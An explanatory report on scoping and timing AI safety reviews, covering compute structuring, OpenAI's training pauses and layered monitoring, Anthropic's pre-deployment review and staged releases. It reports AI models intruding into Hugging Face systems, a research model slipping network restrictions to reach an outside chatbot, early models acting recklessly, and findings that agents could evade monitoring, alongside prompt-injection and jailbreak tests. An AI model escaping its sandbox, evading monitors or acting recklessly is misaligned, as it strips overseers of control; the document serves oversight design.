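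To detect whether the released weights differ from the tested ones, the developer should record a cryptographic hash of each. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. If the two hashes differ, the ancestry record should list every step between the tested and released weights, and someone should decide which tests to repeat. Compression might require a short comparison of scores, while two weeks of training on hacking tasks would require a new hacking test.

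Matching hashes show only that the weights are the same. As OpenAI found after the Hugging Face incident, behaviour also depends on a model's instructions and surrounding software, so the record should include those and any tools. A deferral should be equally specific. The condition "Hacking test before limited release" doesn't name a checkpoint, so the developer could meet it by testing an old one.

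### Detecting divided compute from outside

A company's internal auditor can read its training records, but a regulator usually cannot. A developer could try to stay below a legal limit on compute by spreading its training across several cloud accounts. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) calls this compute structuring, by analogy with splitting bank transactions to keep each one below a reporting limit.

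To avoid review, a developer could split training into jobs that run one after another, passing partly trained weights from each job to the next. It could also run jobs in parallel at different sites that periodically exchange updates, or disguise training as something else, such as a weather simulation.

Their proposal for detecting all three relies on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can run frontier training.
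- Those companies can record basic measurements of each job without seeing the customer's code or data.
- They can verify who their customers are.
- They can share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator.
- Developers want to finish training within about 18 months.

The cloud company first classifies each job. It checks the total number of operations, the number per second and the speed of the connections between machines against a limit for each. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, as does any job that the customer declares to be training. A job that exceeds only one or two limits counts as potential training. Where the legal limit is 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ for a single job, to catch fragments of a larger run.

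For every period of time, the system then adds up a customer's suspicious jobs that ran in sequence, and those that ran in parallel while exchanging large amounts of data. If the total or the rate is too high, the customer is due for an inspection. The system would flag each of Larch's three runs as potential training, and their sum of 1.2 × 10²⁶ would exceed the legal limit.

The limit on speed is meant to catch developers who use very small fragments. Seferis and Fist would set it low enough that anyone staying below it would need at least three years to train a frontier model. For 10²⁶ operations, that is about 10¹⁸ per second, or roughly a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips at their theoretical peak. Erben and colleagues report that Meta used 16,384 H100s to train one of its Llama models. A serious attempt at frontier training would therefore be hard to miss, but many ordinary customers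 might also exceed the limit. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because few companies can afford frontier training, but far more can presumably afford a thousand chips, so inspections could cost more than they expect.

Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible, because dividing a run into successive jobs does not reduce the total computation, and disguising a run can add fake activity but cannot remove the operations that training needs. Their arguments are sound, but they did not test the system on real cloud records.

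The method would fail if developers learned to train frontier models at separate sites with almost no communication between them. Experiments had already cut communication about 500-fold, but only for models of up to about a billion parameters, on four servers with eight chips each. A fixed limit also becomes less meaningful over time. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year, so matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations this year might take only about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year.

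Erben and colleagues are less optimistic and warn that a determined developer might evade checks by splitting its training between cloud companies. The disagreement is largely about whether those companies will share their records, which they have so far done only in part. Their checks are also less independent when the developer owns the cloud company. An internal auditor has an easier task because they can add up the compute directly from the training records, as long as those records include jobs on rented machines.

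### The independent-utility test from highway planning

American environmental law faced a similar problem with roads. If a highway agency studies a long road one stretch at a time, each study may find little harm even though the whole road would do a great deal. Lawyers call this segmentation. ELR's *Swain v. Brinegar* summarises a case in which a court found that officials had wrongly confined an environmental study to one segment of a proposed highway.

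The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) uses three principles to decide what belongs in one study. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2009), a project must connect logical end points and be long enough for a broad environmental assessment. It must have independent utility, meaning it would be usable and a reasonable expense even if nobody built anything else in the area. It must also leave room to consider alternatives for other foreseeable projects. The government reissued these regulations in July 2025, according to eCFR's *Environmental Impact and Related Procedures* (2025), so the current wording may differ.

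A part of Larch could have its own review only if the developer would do that work, and could use the result, even if the later parts never happened. A speech-recognition model that the company sells separately would meet this test. A training run that produces a half-finished checkpoint would probably fail it, so the developer should include that run in the same unit of review as the runs that follow.

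The principle about alternatives also applies well here, because it discourages commitments that make a later refusal harder. If the developer signs contracts to deliver Larch 3 while the review covers only Larch 2, the next reviewer will be under pressure to approve. An approver should ask what starting the current part commits the company to.

The independent utility test is less helpful for successive updates. Larch 2 and Larch 3 are both useful products, so each would pass, even though Larch 3 has nine times the effective compute of the last reviewed model. The developer still needs the fixed baseline to catch that increase. Software also rarely has natural end points like the towns at either end of a road, especially if the developer trains a model continuously.

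The timing also differs, because officials can study a whole road on paper before construction starts, but a developer cannot evaluate a finished model until it has been trained. Parts that fail the test should therefore be reviewed as one unit, but some checks should still happen before the parts are joined, because a half-trained checkpoint can already be worth stealing.

The US Supreme Court has since narrowed environmental reviews. In a 2025 case about a railway in Utah's Uinta Basin, it ruled 8–0 that officials did not have to consider the effects of other projects separate in time or place (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, 2025). The ruling also excludes effects of projects outside the agency's control, according to Kranz and Perls (*The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, 2025).

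A developer could cite the ruling to argue that next year's upgrade is a separate project. The comparison is weak when the same company controls both versions and builds one from the other, but stronger for a product that an unrelated customer might build with Larch. The developer should still consider foreseeable misuse by customers, but it cannot review every product they might make.

### One owner, and one review for similar models

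Someone has to be responsible for the whole unit. Otherwise, each team can truthfully report that its own part passed while a deferred check has no owner. The unit's owner should keep the ancestry record and the list of deferred checks, and decide when the parts count as joined. Teams should need the owner's written approval to move work out of the unit. If the owner leaves, the successor should formally accept the outstanding checks.

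The owner should not be the person whose main goal is to launch the product, because that person benefits from defining the unit under review narrowly. The owner also needs access to the training records, since a team may not realise that its small experiment has become part of a larger model.

A broad unit of review can save work as well as prevent evasion. Suppose the developer has Larch, Larch Mini and a version of Larch for lawyers. If they share a base model and safeguards, three full reviews would repeat many tests. One review could examine the shared parts once, leaving more time for the differences. The European Commission accepts that developers may be able to build some risk-reduction measures once and apply them to all their models.

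Grouping also means a developer gains little by calling a new variant a separate project, because the variant joins an existing unit and takes on that unit's history and outstanding checks. Grouping also lets reviewers consider risks from several models together, such as one model writing code that another is supposed to check.

A group's approval can end up covering a model that nobody examined. For each harm, testers should therefore choose the model in the group that seems most likely to cause it. This may not be the largest model, since a smaller one with extra training in biology might give better advice on weapons. The sign-off should list the group's members and the changes that would require a separate review, such as new tools, weaker safeguards or publication of the weights. For example, if Larch Mini will run on customers' own computers, it needs its own review because the developer's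 monitoring will not work there.

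## Checking models during training and before internal use

After deciding what a review covers, a developer must decide how much of it to do while the model is still changing. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic faced this decision with models far more capable than their predecessors. OpenAI held back parts of its Astra model's training, and Anthropic delayed staff access to Claude Mythos Preview by a day. The early checks gave both companies grounds to continue, but both later ran into problems that those checks had not revealed.

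### OpenAI's pauses in training

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI stopped the research-cluster runs that let frontier models execute code or use internet-connected tools. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

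OpenAI had to pause training again in the autumn. The table's September and October entries draw on Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* and Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Finding or event | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | OpenAI judges its research environments too weak | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models |
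| 6–7 August | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra | Astra work that does not meet stricter controls stops |
| 18 August | OpenAI describes its new requirements | The largest planned run stays on hold, while smaller runs and tests continue |
| 28 August | The new requirements are in place | The large run restarts, while some small experimental runs stay on hold |
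| 1 September | OpenAI announces that Astra meets the Critical threshold | OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 20 September | A research model in training gets around its network restrictions | OpenAI stops that run, then all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models |
| 1 October | | Training resumes after 11 days |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused only some aspects of training in August. This was closer to withdrawing permission for a whole class of risky work and restoring it case by case than to the complete stop some headlines suggested. Withdrawing permission first has an advantage over reviewing workloads while they run, because a workload that nobody has examined stays off.

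A workload that ran model-written code could resume only with stronger isolation. OpenAI also designed its network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable, cut back standing privileges and began using its own models to attack the boundaries in simulations.

Safety and alignment workloads moved to the new environments first. That order makes sense if they produce the evidence that everyone else is waiting for. But a safety workload can be as dangerous as any other, and the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion was a safety workload. Larch's developer could give such work priority without giving it an easier test.

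Four days after the restart, OpenAI published encouraging results. It had added decoy targets to the hardest tasks from the July evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra attacked them in none.

That large difference is some reason to think Astra would behave better in the same situation. It is weaker evidence about the large training run, because OpenAI had held back that run for *future* versions of Astra. Testing the starting checkpoint cannot show how the run will change the model, so the run also needs isolation and monitoring that would work even if the tests were misleading.

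### A duty that begins with a test result

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical capability level. A test can detect a capability only after the model has it, so by the time this requirement applies, the model has already been running, and its checkpoints have been stored, under protections meant for a less capable model.

Suppose Larch's developer tests a checkpoint for hacking ability every 14 days and takes 3 days to analyse the results. If Larch crosses the threshold just after a test, the developer will find out 17 days later. Weekly tests would cut the longest delay to 10 days, and faster analysis would cut it a little more, but no schedule would eliminate it.

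We don't know when Astra acquired its abilities. OpenAI made its Critical finding on the night of 6 August, from evaluations over the previous few days, and only then paused the work that fell short. Some of Astra's training had already been through the two-week pause, so luck may have covered part of the gap between Astra acquiring the abilities and OpenAI finding them. OpenAI had tightened its research environments because of a different model's behaviour. Without the July incident, it would have had weaker isolation and much less monitoring when it made the Critical finding.

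OpenAI did avoid a second delay by acting when it could not rule out that Astra had the ability. It took another 25 days to announce that Astra met the threshold, and it could have argued that the duty applied only from then, because its rule was written for a model that "reaches" Critical. A developer writing its own rule should require safeguards when it cannot rule the ability out. Otherwise, the people running the tests can postpone the safeguards just by asking for more evidence.

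A developer can start strict controls early without applying them to every run from the first day, which would slow a lot of harmless research. It can set the trigger well below the dangerous level, so that a model scoring halfway to that level already gets the full controls. It can also base the decision on something it knows before training begins, such as which model the new one is meant to surpass.

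OpenAI's August monitoring rule comes close to the latter. It applies to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI builds a successor to Sol, it can presume from the start that the rule applies, without waiting for a hacking test. Sometimes the successor will turn out to be less capable than Sol and OpenAI will have monitored it unnecessarily, which seems a tolerable mistake.

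Even with a good trigger, the developer still has to protect older checkpoints. If Larch crosses the threshold on 3 March and the developer learns of it on 20 March, every checkpoint saved in between needs the new protection too, because a thief who stole any of them would have a model above the threshold.

### What monitoring costs and what it covers

OpenAI's monitoring works in layers, so that it can check everything with little compute and use more on what looks suspicious. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the unit of text a model produces). When a detector flags something, a second model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. An investigating agent then reconstructs the case from the full history. For sensitive work, another automated stage compares the case with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

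OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5 per cent of the traffic that the first detectors did not flag. This is useful to an auditor, who can use the sample to estimate how many problems the detectors missed. If the reviewers find three real problems in it, the detectors probably missed about 60 in all (3 ÷ 0.05), provided that the second layer recognises the problems in the sample.

According to OpenAI, the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it covers, though the share varies a lot between workloads. Inference is the computation a model does when it produces output, which in reinforcement learning means attempting the training tasks. If a ten-week run on Larch used all the available chips for inference, adding the monitoring on the same hardware would stretch it to twelve weeks. Real runs also use compute to update the weights, so the delay would be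 shorter. For a long run, the delay is at most of the same order as the pause OpenAI had just taken, but a developer faces it on every run.

OpenAI aims to issue the most severe alerts within 30 minutes of suspicious activity surfacing. The alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who then have another 30 minutes to clear the alert or pause the work. If both steps take the full time, a model could carry on for an hour. That would have been fast enough in July, when OpenAI estimates the newer monitors would have given more than a day's warning. It may be too slow for a model that needs only a few minutes to delete data or send out a password.

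In October, researchers from METR and Redwood Research reported that some of OpenAI's internal agent activity had not been monitored and that agents could in principle have evaded monitoring of the rest, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. OpenAI says it has since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that the reviewers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and that OpenAI was already expanding it.

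OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a monitoring system that has been expanded to cover every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra. Anyone relying on monitoring to justify a deferral should still ask for the current coverage figure for the particular workload, because a company can have excellent monitors and not have switched them on for that run, as happened in July.

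#### The alert that did not stop the run

An incident in September tested the new arrangements. A research model that was supposed to have no live internet access found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to question an outside chatbot. Business Standard quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case for the run had assumed both that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did.

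The first assumption failed and the second held. The monitors flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically, although staff had expected it to, and there was confusion about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

That delay is more worrying than the gap in the network. A month after OpenAI announced its 30-minute limit, the run went on for five times that long, even though the alert was correct. The model did little harm in that time, but an approver who had postponed another check on the condition of "monitoring with a 30-minute response" would have been relying on a response time that OpenAI did not meet.

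OpenAI has since built what it calls a Control Room, which can halt further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. OpenAI explained in November that the control sits in the shared systems that run the models, so individual research teams do not have to build their own. Someone still has to give the instruction, and a developer can test whether and how quickly they will by staging an alert during a live run.

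OpenAI also decided not to resume training that model, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. A penalty makes an action less likely next time but cannot undo the attempt. This is another reason to be careful with the argument that a problem seen in training is acceptable because training will remove it.

### Safety cases for training runs

A week after the September incident, OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training. The earlier decisions about Astra had dealt with particular models and workloads. The guidelines are meant to make such decisions routine.

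According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's training team has to write a case for a training run. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissenting report with an independent view of the risk, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the case and for the response to any incident.

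Under the Preparedness Framework, the safety group recommends and the chief executive decides. Under the guidelines, one unconvinced reviewer can stop a run, which makes it harder to dismiss a doubt in order to meet a launch date. But a veto is only useful if reviewers are willing to use it, and all the named reviewers work for the company that wants the model. The dissenting report helps because it leaves a written objection that the board's safety committee or an auditor can find later.

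The guidelines also call for a plan to pause every affected run as soon as something new, such as a security flaw, undermines the case. They call for a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. In September someone acknowledged the alert but the run continued, so Larch's developer would want a second timer that stops only when someone records a decision.

OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings surprises. That warning also applies to the September case. One of its assumptions proved false, though the case had stated them clearly enough for OpenAI to know at once which one had failed.

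A bigger limitation for deferrals is that the guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The safety case for training relies heavily on the model being isolated. Once a model enters internal use, OpenAI's staff can connect it to more of the internet, to Slack, to code repositories and to internal infrastructure. The main argument for safety in training then no longer applies, even if the weights have not changed. A developer that carries its training sign-off over to internal use therefore skips a necessary check, though it may believe the check would be redundant.

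### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Anthropic was worried enough to hold the model back from its own staff for a 24-hour alignment review, which examined whether the model behaved as the company intended. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says this was the first time the company had done such a review before widespread internal use of a model.

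Anthropic held back agentic use, in which the model acts through tools, to check first that the model would not damage the company's internal systems. Staff ran about a dozen tests in parallel to fit them into the day. The model passed, and on 24 February Anthropic opened an early version to its employees.

A day is short compared with the six weeks of staff use that followed, and it adds little to a release schedule. It was also sensible at that stage to focus the review on whether the model was likely to wreck a server, since nobody needed to know on 24 February how it would treat members of the public.

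In retrospect, the review missed the worst of the model's behaviour, which appeared only while Anthropic was monitoring its staff's use of the model. The card describes early internal versions that, in rare cases, acted recklessly to achieve goals users had set. Anthropic nevertheless calls Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained, by essentially every measure available. Both can be true because a model that behaves better than its predecessors nearly all the time can still, being so capable, do more damage on the few occasions when it doesn't.

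#### Why a day of tests misses rare behaviour

Suppose the developer runs a dozen tests on Larch, with 250 attempts each, and sees no misbehaviour in any of the 3,000 attempts. If Larch misbehaved in a fraction *p* of attempts, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 in 1,000. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, but not that it is much lower.

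If staff give Larch 20,000 tasks a day, a rate just under 1 in 1,000 would mean nearly 20 incidents on the first day. To get the limit down to 1 in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 attempts without an incident, more than many companies could run and examine in 24 hours.

The calculation also makes the test look more reliable than it is, because it assumes that the attempts resemble real work. Staff give a model longer and stranger tasks than a test designer thinks of, on systems with years of accumulated faults. The model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Sheahan (2026) similarly argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only in the full range of real use after public release, however much a developer tests in the lab.

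Some of this can happen earlier. Anthropic's fuller assessment includes a test of destructive behaviour built from transcripts of Claude Code, its coding tool. Before any employee gets access to a new model, a developer could have it redo tasks from such transcripts in an isolated copy of the developer's systems. That would bring realistic work into the 24 hours, though it would still leave out tasks that staff give the new model because it is more capable than the old one.

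The full alignment assessment takes up about ninety pages of the system card. It covers behavioural tests, reports from staff who had used the model, studies of the model's internal workings, outside testing, and checks for deliberate underperformance in evaluations. Some of this work took too long to fit into a one-day review, and staff could not have reported on the model before they had access to it.

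#### After Mythos Preview

Anthropic's August risk report suggests that the company still routinely reviews models before internal deployment. An auditor of a later Claude model should check whether the list of tests has changed since February. If the reckless actions found in internal use did not lead to a new test, the company has repeated the procedure and learned little from its failure.

They should also ask which version the review covered, since Anthropic reviewed an *early* version of Mythos Preview. If Larch's staff receive a new checkpoint every week, the developer needs to decide which changes require another day of tests.

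With a 24-hour limit, staff know the delay will be short, but a result may still be unclear when the day ends. If access opens automatically at that point, a slow test counts as a pass. For Larch, the rule should keep the model closed until a named person has recorded a decision.

A company can also withdraw access to a model after granting it, as OpenAI has done. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that the company had taken down "a well loved system" for further testing, even though this slowed its own research somewhat. The model was unreleased, and the problems had been found during internal use. A deferred check should work this way, with later evidence changing what people may do. Withdrawing access probably gets harder each month, as more of the company's work comes to depend on the model.

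### Checking coarsely first and more fully later

Both cases favour doing a rough check early and a thorough one later. The argument is easiest to see by taking each half away.

If Larch's developer did only the early check, it would have one day's evidence about an unfinished model. It would miss rare behaviour, as Anthropic did. It would also have no planned point for acting on the evidence from six weeks of staff use, which may well be the best it ever gets.

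If the developer did only the later check, staff would spend those six weeks using a model that hadn't had even basic checks. If a model deletes files in one task out of fifty, the chance of missing this in 250 attempts is under 1 per cent. Looking for it would take a day, and the developer would find it hard to justify skipping that to someone whose files the model had deleted.

The two checks therefore find different faults, and the early one takes few resources. Deferring the fuller check is justified because the remaining faults are rare and internal use exposes fewer people than release. This holds only if the company can survive the rare faults. Anthropic's monitoring of early staff use included an automated review that ran offline, too late to prevent anything. If Larch can reach the backups or the training code for the next model, the company may not survive even one incident, so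 the developer should withhold that access until the fuller check is done.

The main argument against the combination is that a pass changes how people behave. Staff can easily repeat that the model "passed the alignment review", and after a few weeks they may forget that the review lasted only a day. They may then give the model permissions that the tests didn't cover, whereas they might have been more careful without an early check.

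I expect this to happen at most companies, but the remedy is to make the pass smaller. It could cover twenty engineers and give Larch no access to training code. The developer could then widen access as clean, monitored sessions accumulate. By the same arithmetic, 30,000 sessions without a serious incident suggest a rate below about 1 in 10,000. If the monitors catch only half of all incidents, that limit rises to about 1 in 5,000, so the quality of the monitoring determines how quickly access can grow.

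thezvi raises a different worry about learning from internal use. A company that keeps patching the latest problem, he writes, is "sitting on a time bomb". Each fix removes a behaviour that somebody noticed, and it may leave the underlying cause in place while taking away the warning signs. Nothing in either company's account rules this out. It is a reason to have the later check include methods that do not depend on noticing bad behaviour, such as examining the model's internals, and to keep some tests out of training so that the model cannot learn to pass them.

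OpenAI seems to hold a similar view about combining methods. *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides the work among fixed tests for known risks, monitoring in training and use, and adversarial audits, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Each method has weaknesses that another partly covers. Fixed tests suit the early check because they are ready before internal use begins, while monitoring of real use can start only afterward.

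### Apollo Research's four claims

After the early check, once staff are using the model, the company needs a way to decide whether to let them continue. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is trying out a plan for this at OpenAI. The plan concerns subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developer's intentions, and breaks the question into four claims that evidence could support or undermine. thezvi sets them out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

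| Claim | Earliest useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert | During training, from the data, rewards and records of changes |
| Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it | Before internal use, on a checkpoint |
| The model has not attempted subversion in internal use | Only after staff have begun using it |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Before internal use, by testing the monitors on known examples |

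A developer can at least partly check three of the four claims before any employee gets access. The third has to wait, and it depends on the fourth. If a model can plan sabotage without leaving any trace in its reasoning, a month without visible attempts is poor evidence that it made none. A developer that wants to defer part of this review should therefore settle the fourth claim first. Many people would probably leave it until last, because testing monitors feels less urgent than testing the model.

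Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems have flagged. That is nearly three times as long as Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before its announcement. Companies are unlikely to keep a model from their employees for that long, so an assessment this deep will usually overlap with internal use, and companies will have to rely on the short early check for the first weeks.

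The work is part of a wider trial that OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The other assessors are METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi welcomes the trial and thinks the assessors are well chosen, but argues that it falls short of the pledge that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. He seems to be right, since the assessors get only what OpenAI agrees each evaluation needs, and if they have to ask for a log, they must first suspect that it matters.

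Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

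Larch's developer could use the four claims without an outside assessor. In its sign-off for internal use, it would give the evidence for each claim, list any that are outstanding, and say when it will return to them. If the claim about detectable reasoning is still outstanding, the developer has no sound basis for postponing the others, because it would be relying on internal use to reveal problems it might not be able to see.

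## Letting a check wait for limited release

Some questions about a model can't be answered well until outsiders use it. Larch's developer can pay people to attack the model but can't think of everything that thousands of strangers will try. OpenAI faced this limit with deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes 197 attempts to make the finished tool answer with a word such as "hacked" by putting malicious instructions in the material it read. None succeeded, but OpenAI still expected some real attacks to be more advanced than its tests.

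For questions like this, the full check can't happen before limited release, so it can reasonably wait until then. But this applies only to evidence that requires outsiders. OpenAI could run its 197 attempts without customers, so a plan to learn from users would not have justified postponing them.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI tried an early version of this approach with GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. When it announced the model in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions, fearing that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI published the rest over the next nine months. The table gives sizes in parameters, another word for weights.

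| Month in 2019 | Version published | What OpenAI wanted to learn | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Whether people would try to misuse it | Some talk of misuse on public forums, by people with little technical skill |
| May | 355 million | Whether researchers could detect the model's text and measure its biases | A simple detector was right 88 per cent of the time for the smallest version and 74 per cent for the largest |
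| August | 774 million | How outside partners would judge the risks of the full version | Readers found the full version only slightly more credible than this one |
| November | 1.5 billion | How a complete staged release works, as a test case for other developers | No strong evidence of misuse up to that point |

According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" only in May. In February, it decided to withhold the model, and the plan to release it in stages came later.

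Four academic partners also studied the full version before its public release. Cornell University examined how easily its text would fool people, and the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists could use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether its text could still be detected after the model was fine-tuned. OpenAI said in its August update that it planned to publish the full version within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this.

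One result from the partners did influence the decision. Cornell's readers gave the three larger versions credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, from smallest to largest. OpenAI became more inclined to publish the full version because the last increase was so small.

Other findings were less reassuring. Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's best detector caught about 95 per cent of the full version's text, but the company had said in August that a usable detector would probably need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. If a website received a million posts, 1 per cent of them written by GPT-2, a detector that was wrong 5 per cent of the time in either direction would flag 9,500 GPT-2 posts and 49,500 human ones. About five in six of the flagged posts would therefore be written by people.

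OpenAI published the model anyway, and by then withholding it had lost much of its value. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Solaiman and colleagues mention one group that published a similar model.

It is hard to tell how much the staging helped. The day after the February announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academic researchers had reacted mostly negatively. Critics claimed that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it only for publicity. The lack of visible misuse is consistent with both their view and OpenAI's. OpenAI monitored public forums, where it could observe amateurs but not a government agency or a sophisticated criminal group.

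The May result points to a problem with releasing smaller versions first. Anyone who had tested the detector only on the smallest version would have overestimated how well it worked on the largest. OpenAI avoided this by publishing sample text from all four sizes. A developer that releases Larch Mini to learn about Larch would need similar evidence from Larch itself, such as sample outputs, because the smaller model may not be capable enough to reveal the harm.

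### Limiting who gets the full model

Companies now usually release the strongest model early but restrict who can use its most dangerous abilities. The table describes three cases from 2026.

| Release | Checked beforehand | Left to learn | What would widen access | What could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Abilities and behaviour, by staff and outside groups that included government bodies | What safeguards a general release would need | Safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably | Presumably a breach of terms that allow only cybersecurity work |
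| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Abilities, behaviour and filters, with outside attempts to defeat the filters | Which harmless requests the filters block, and new ways around them | More precise filters for Fable, and a system of applications for Mythos | A government order, which did so that month |
| Astra's advanced cyber functions, September | Hacking ability, refusals and respect for restrictions | How often the safeguards interrupt legitimate work | Experience with the first testers, then a larger programme for defenders | Monitors that stop suspicious tasks, and stricter refusals for risky accounts |

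After the internal checks already described, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software. It published a full system card even though the public could not use the model. According to the card, the company's scaling policy did not require it to restrict access, so Anthropic could have lifted the restriction without breaching the policy. It planned to apply what it learned from this limited use when releasing later models and designing their safeguards.

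Anthropic then released one model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 is open to everyone, and separate AI systems screen its requests. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model answers instead. Mythos 5 doesn't have the cybersecurity filters, and Anthropic gave it to the partners that already had Mythos Preview.

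Anthropic made the filters too broad on purpose so that it could release Fable sooner. The biology filter catches most requests in the field, including harmless ones. This is a good way to learn from real use because the mistakes do little harm. A biologist gets a weaker answer, and the company can narrow the filter later. If the filter were too loose, the company might learn of the fault only after someone had used an answer to cause harm.

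One test of the filters was still inconclusive at launch. Outside hackers, offered rewards by Anthropic, had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around the safeguards for almost any request. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic responded that nobody can rule out such methods, so it aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can detect them before people use them widely. This approach is defensible if the monitoring works. An approver in the same position should also write down what the company will do if the testers succeed the following week.

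OpenAI measured Astra's hacking ability with the broader access that approved defenders would get, so the results describe the riskier version. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test attempts to get disallowed cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That left about 1 in 12 attempts for the filters and monitors to catch. OpenAI expected its safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run. It gave the advanced functions to a small group of testers before extending them through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders.

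A developer cannot learn much about misuse from a programme for vetted defenders. A hospital's security team will find out whether Mythos 5 is useful, and perhaps whether it deletes files by accident, but the team won't try to hack a power station. Fable, with its filters on, provides better evidence of what malicious users attempt. A developer that defers a misuse check until a release to trusted partners may therefore finish the release without doing the check.

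Some release stages are unrelated to safety. Anthropic also introduced Fable to subscribers in steps because it was unsure it had enough computing capacity. It included Fable in subscription plans until 22 June and planned to charge for it separately from 23 June. A reviewer who sees "phased rollout" in a deferral request should ask what the phases are meant to establish.

### "Experimental" releases and late system cards

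Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a system card. OpenAI had released deep research without a system card a few weeks earlier. TIME counted 22 days between the release and the document's publication in both cases, but the two releases were otherwise quite different.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Deep research |
|---|---|---|
| First outside access | 25 March 2025, as an "experimental" model | Early February 2025, for subscribers paying $200 a month |
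| Access before the document appeared | All free users, in the hundreds of millions | The same subscribers |
| Testing before release, by the company's account | Internal development and assurance evaluations | Safety tests, evaluations under its framework and governance reviews |
| Testing after first access | The UK AI Security Institute received the model | More human and automated tests before wider access |
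| First safety document | Mid-April, with details of specific evaluations on 28 April | 25 February |

Google's Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, said on 3 April that the model lacked a report because it was experimental. She said such releases were meant to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. But Google had offered the model to all its free users by then, so the "experimental" label described Google's plans for the model but did not really limit who could use it.

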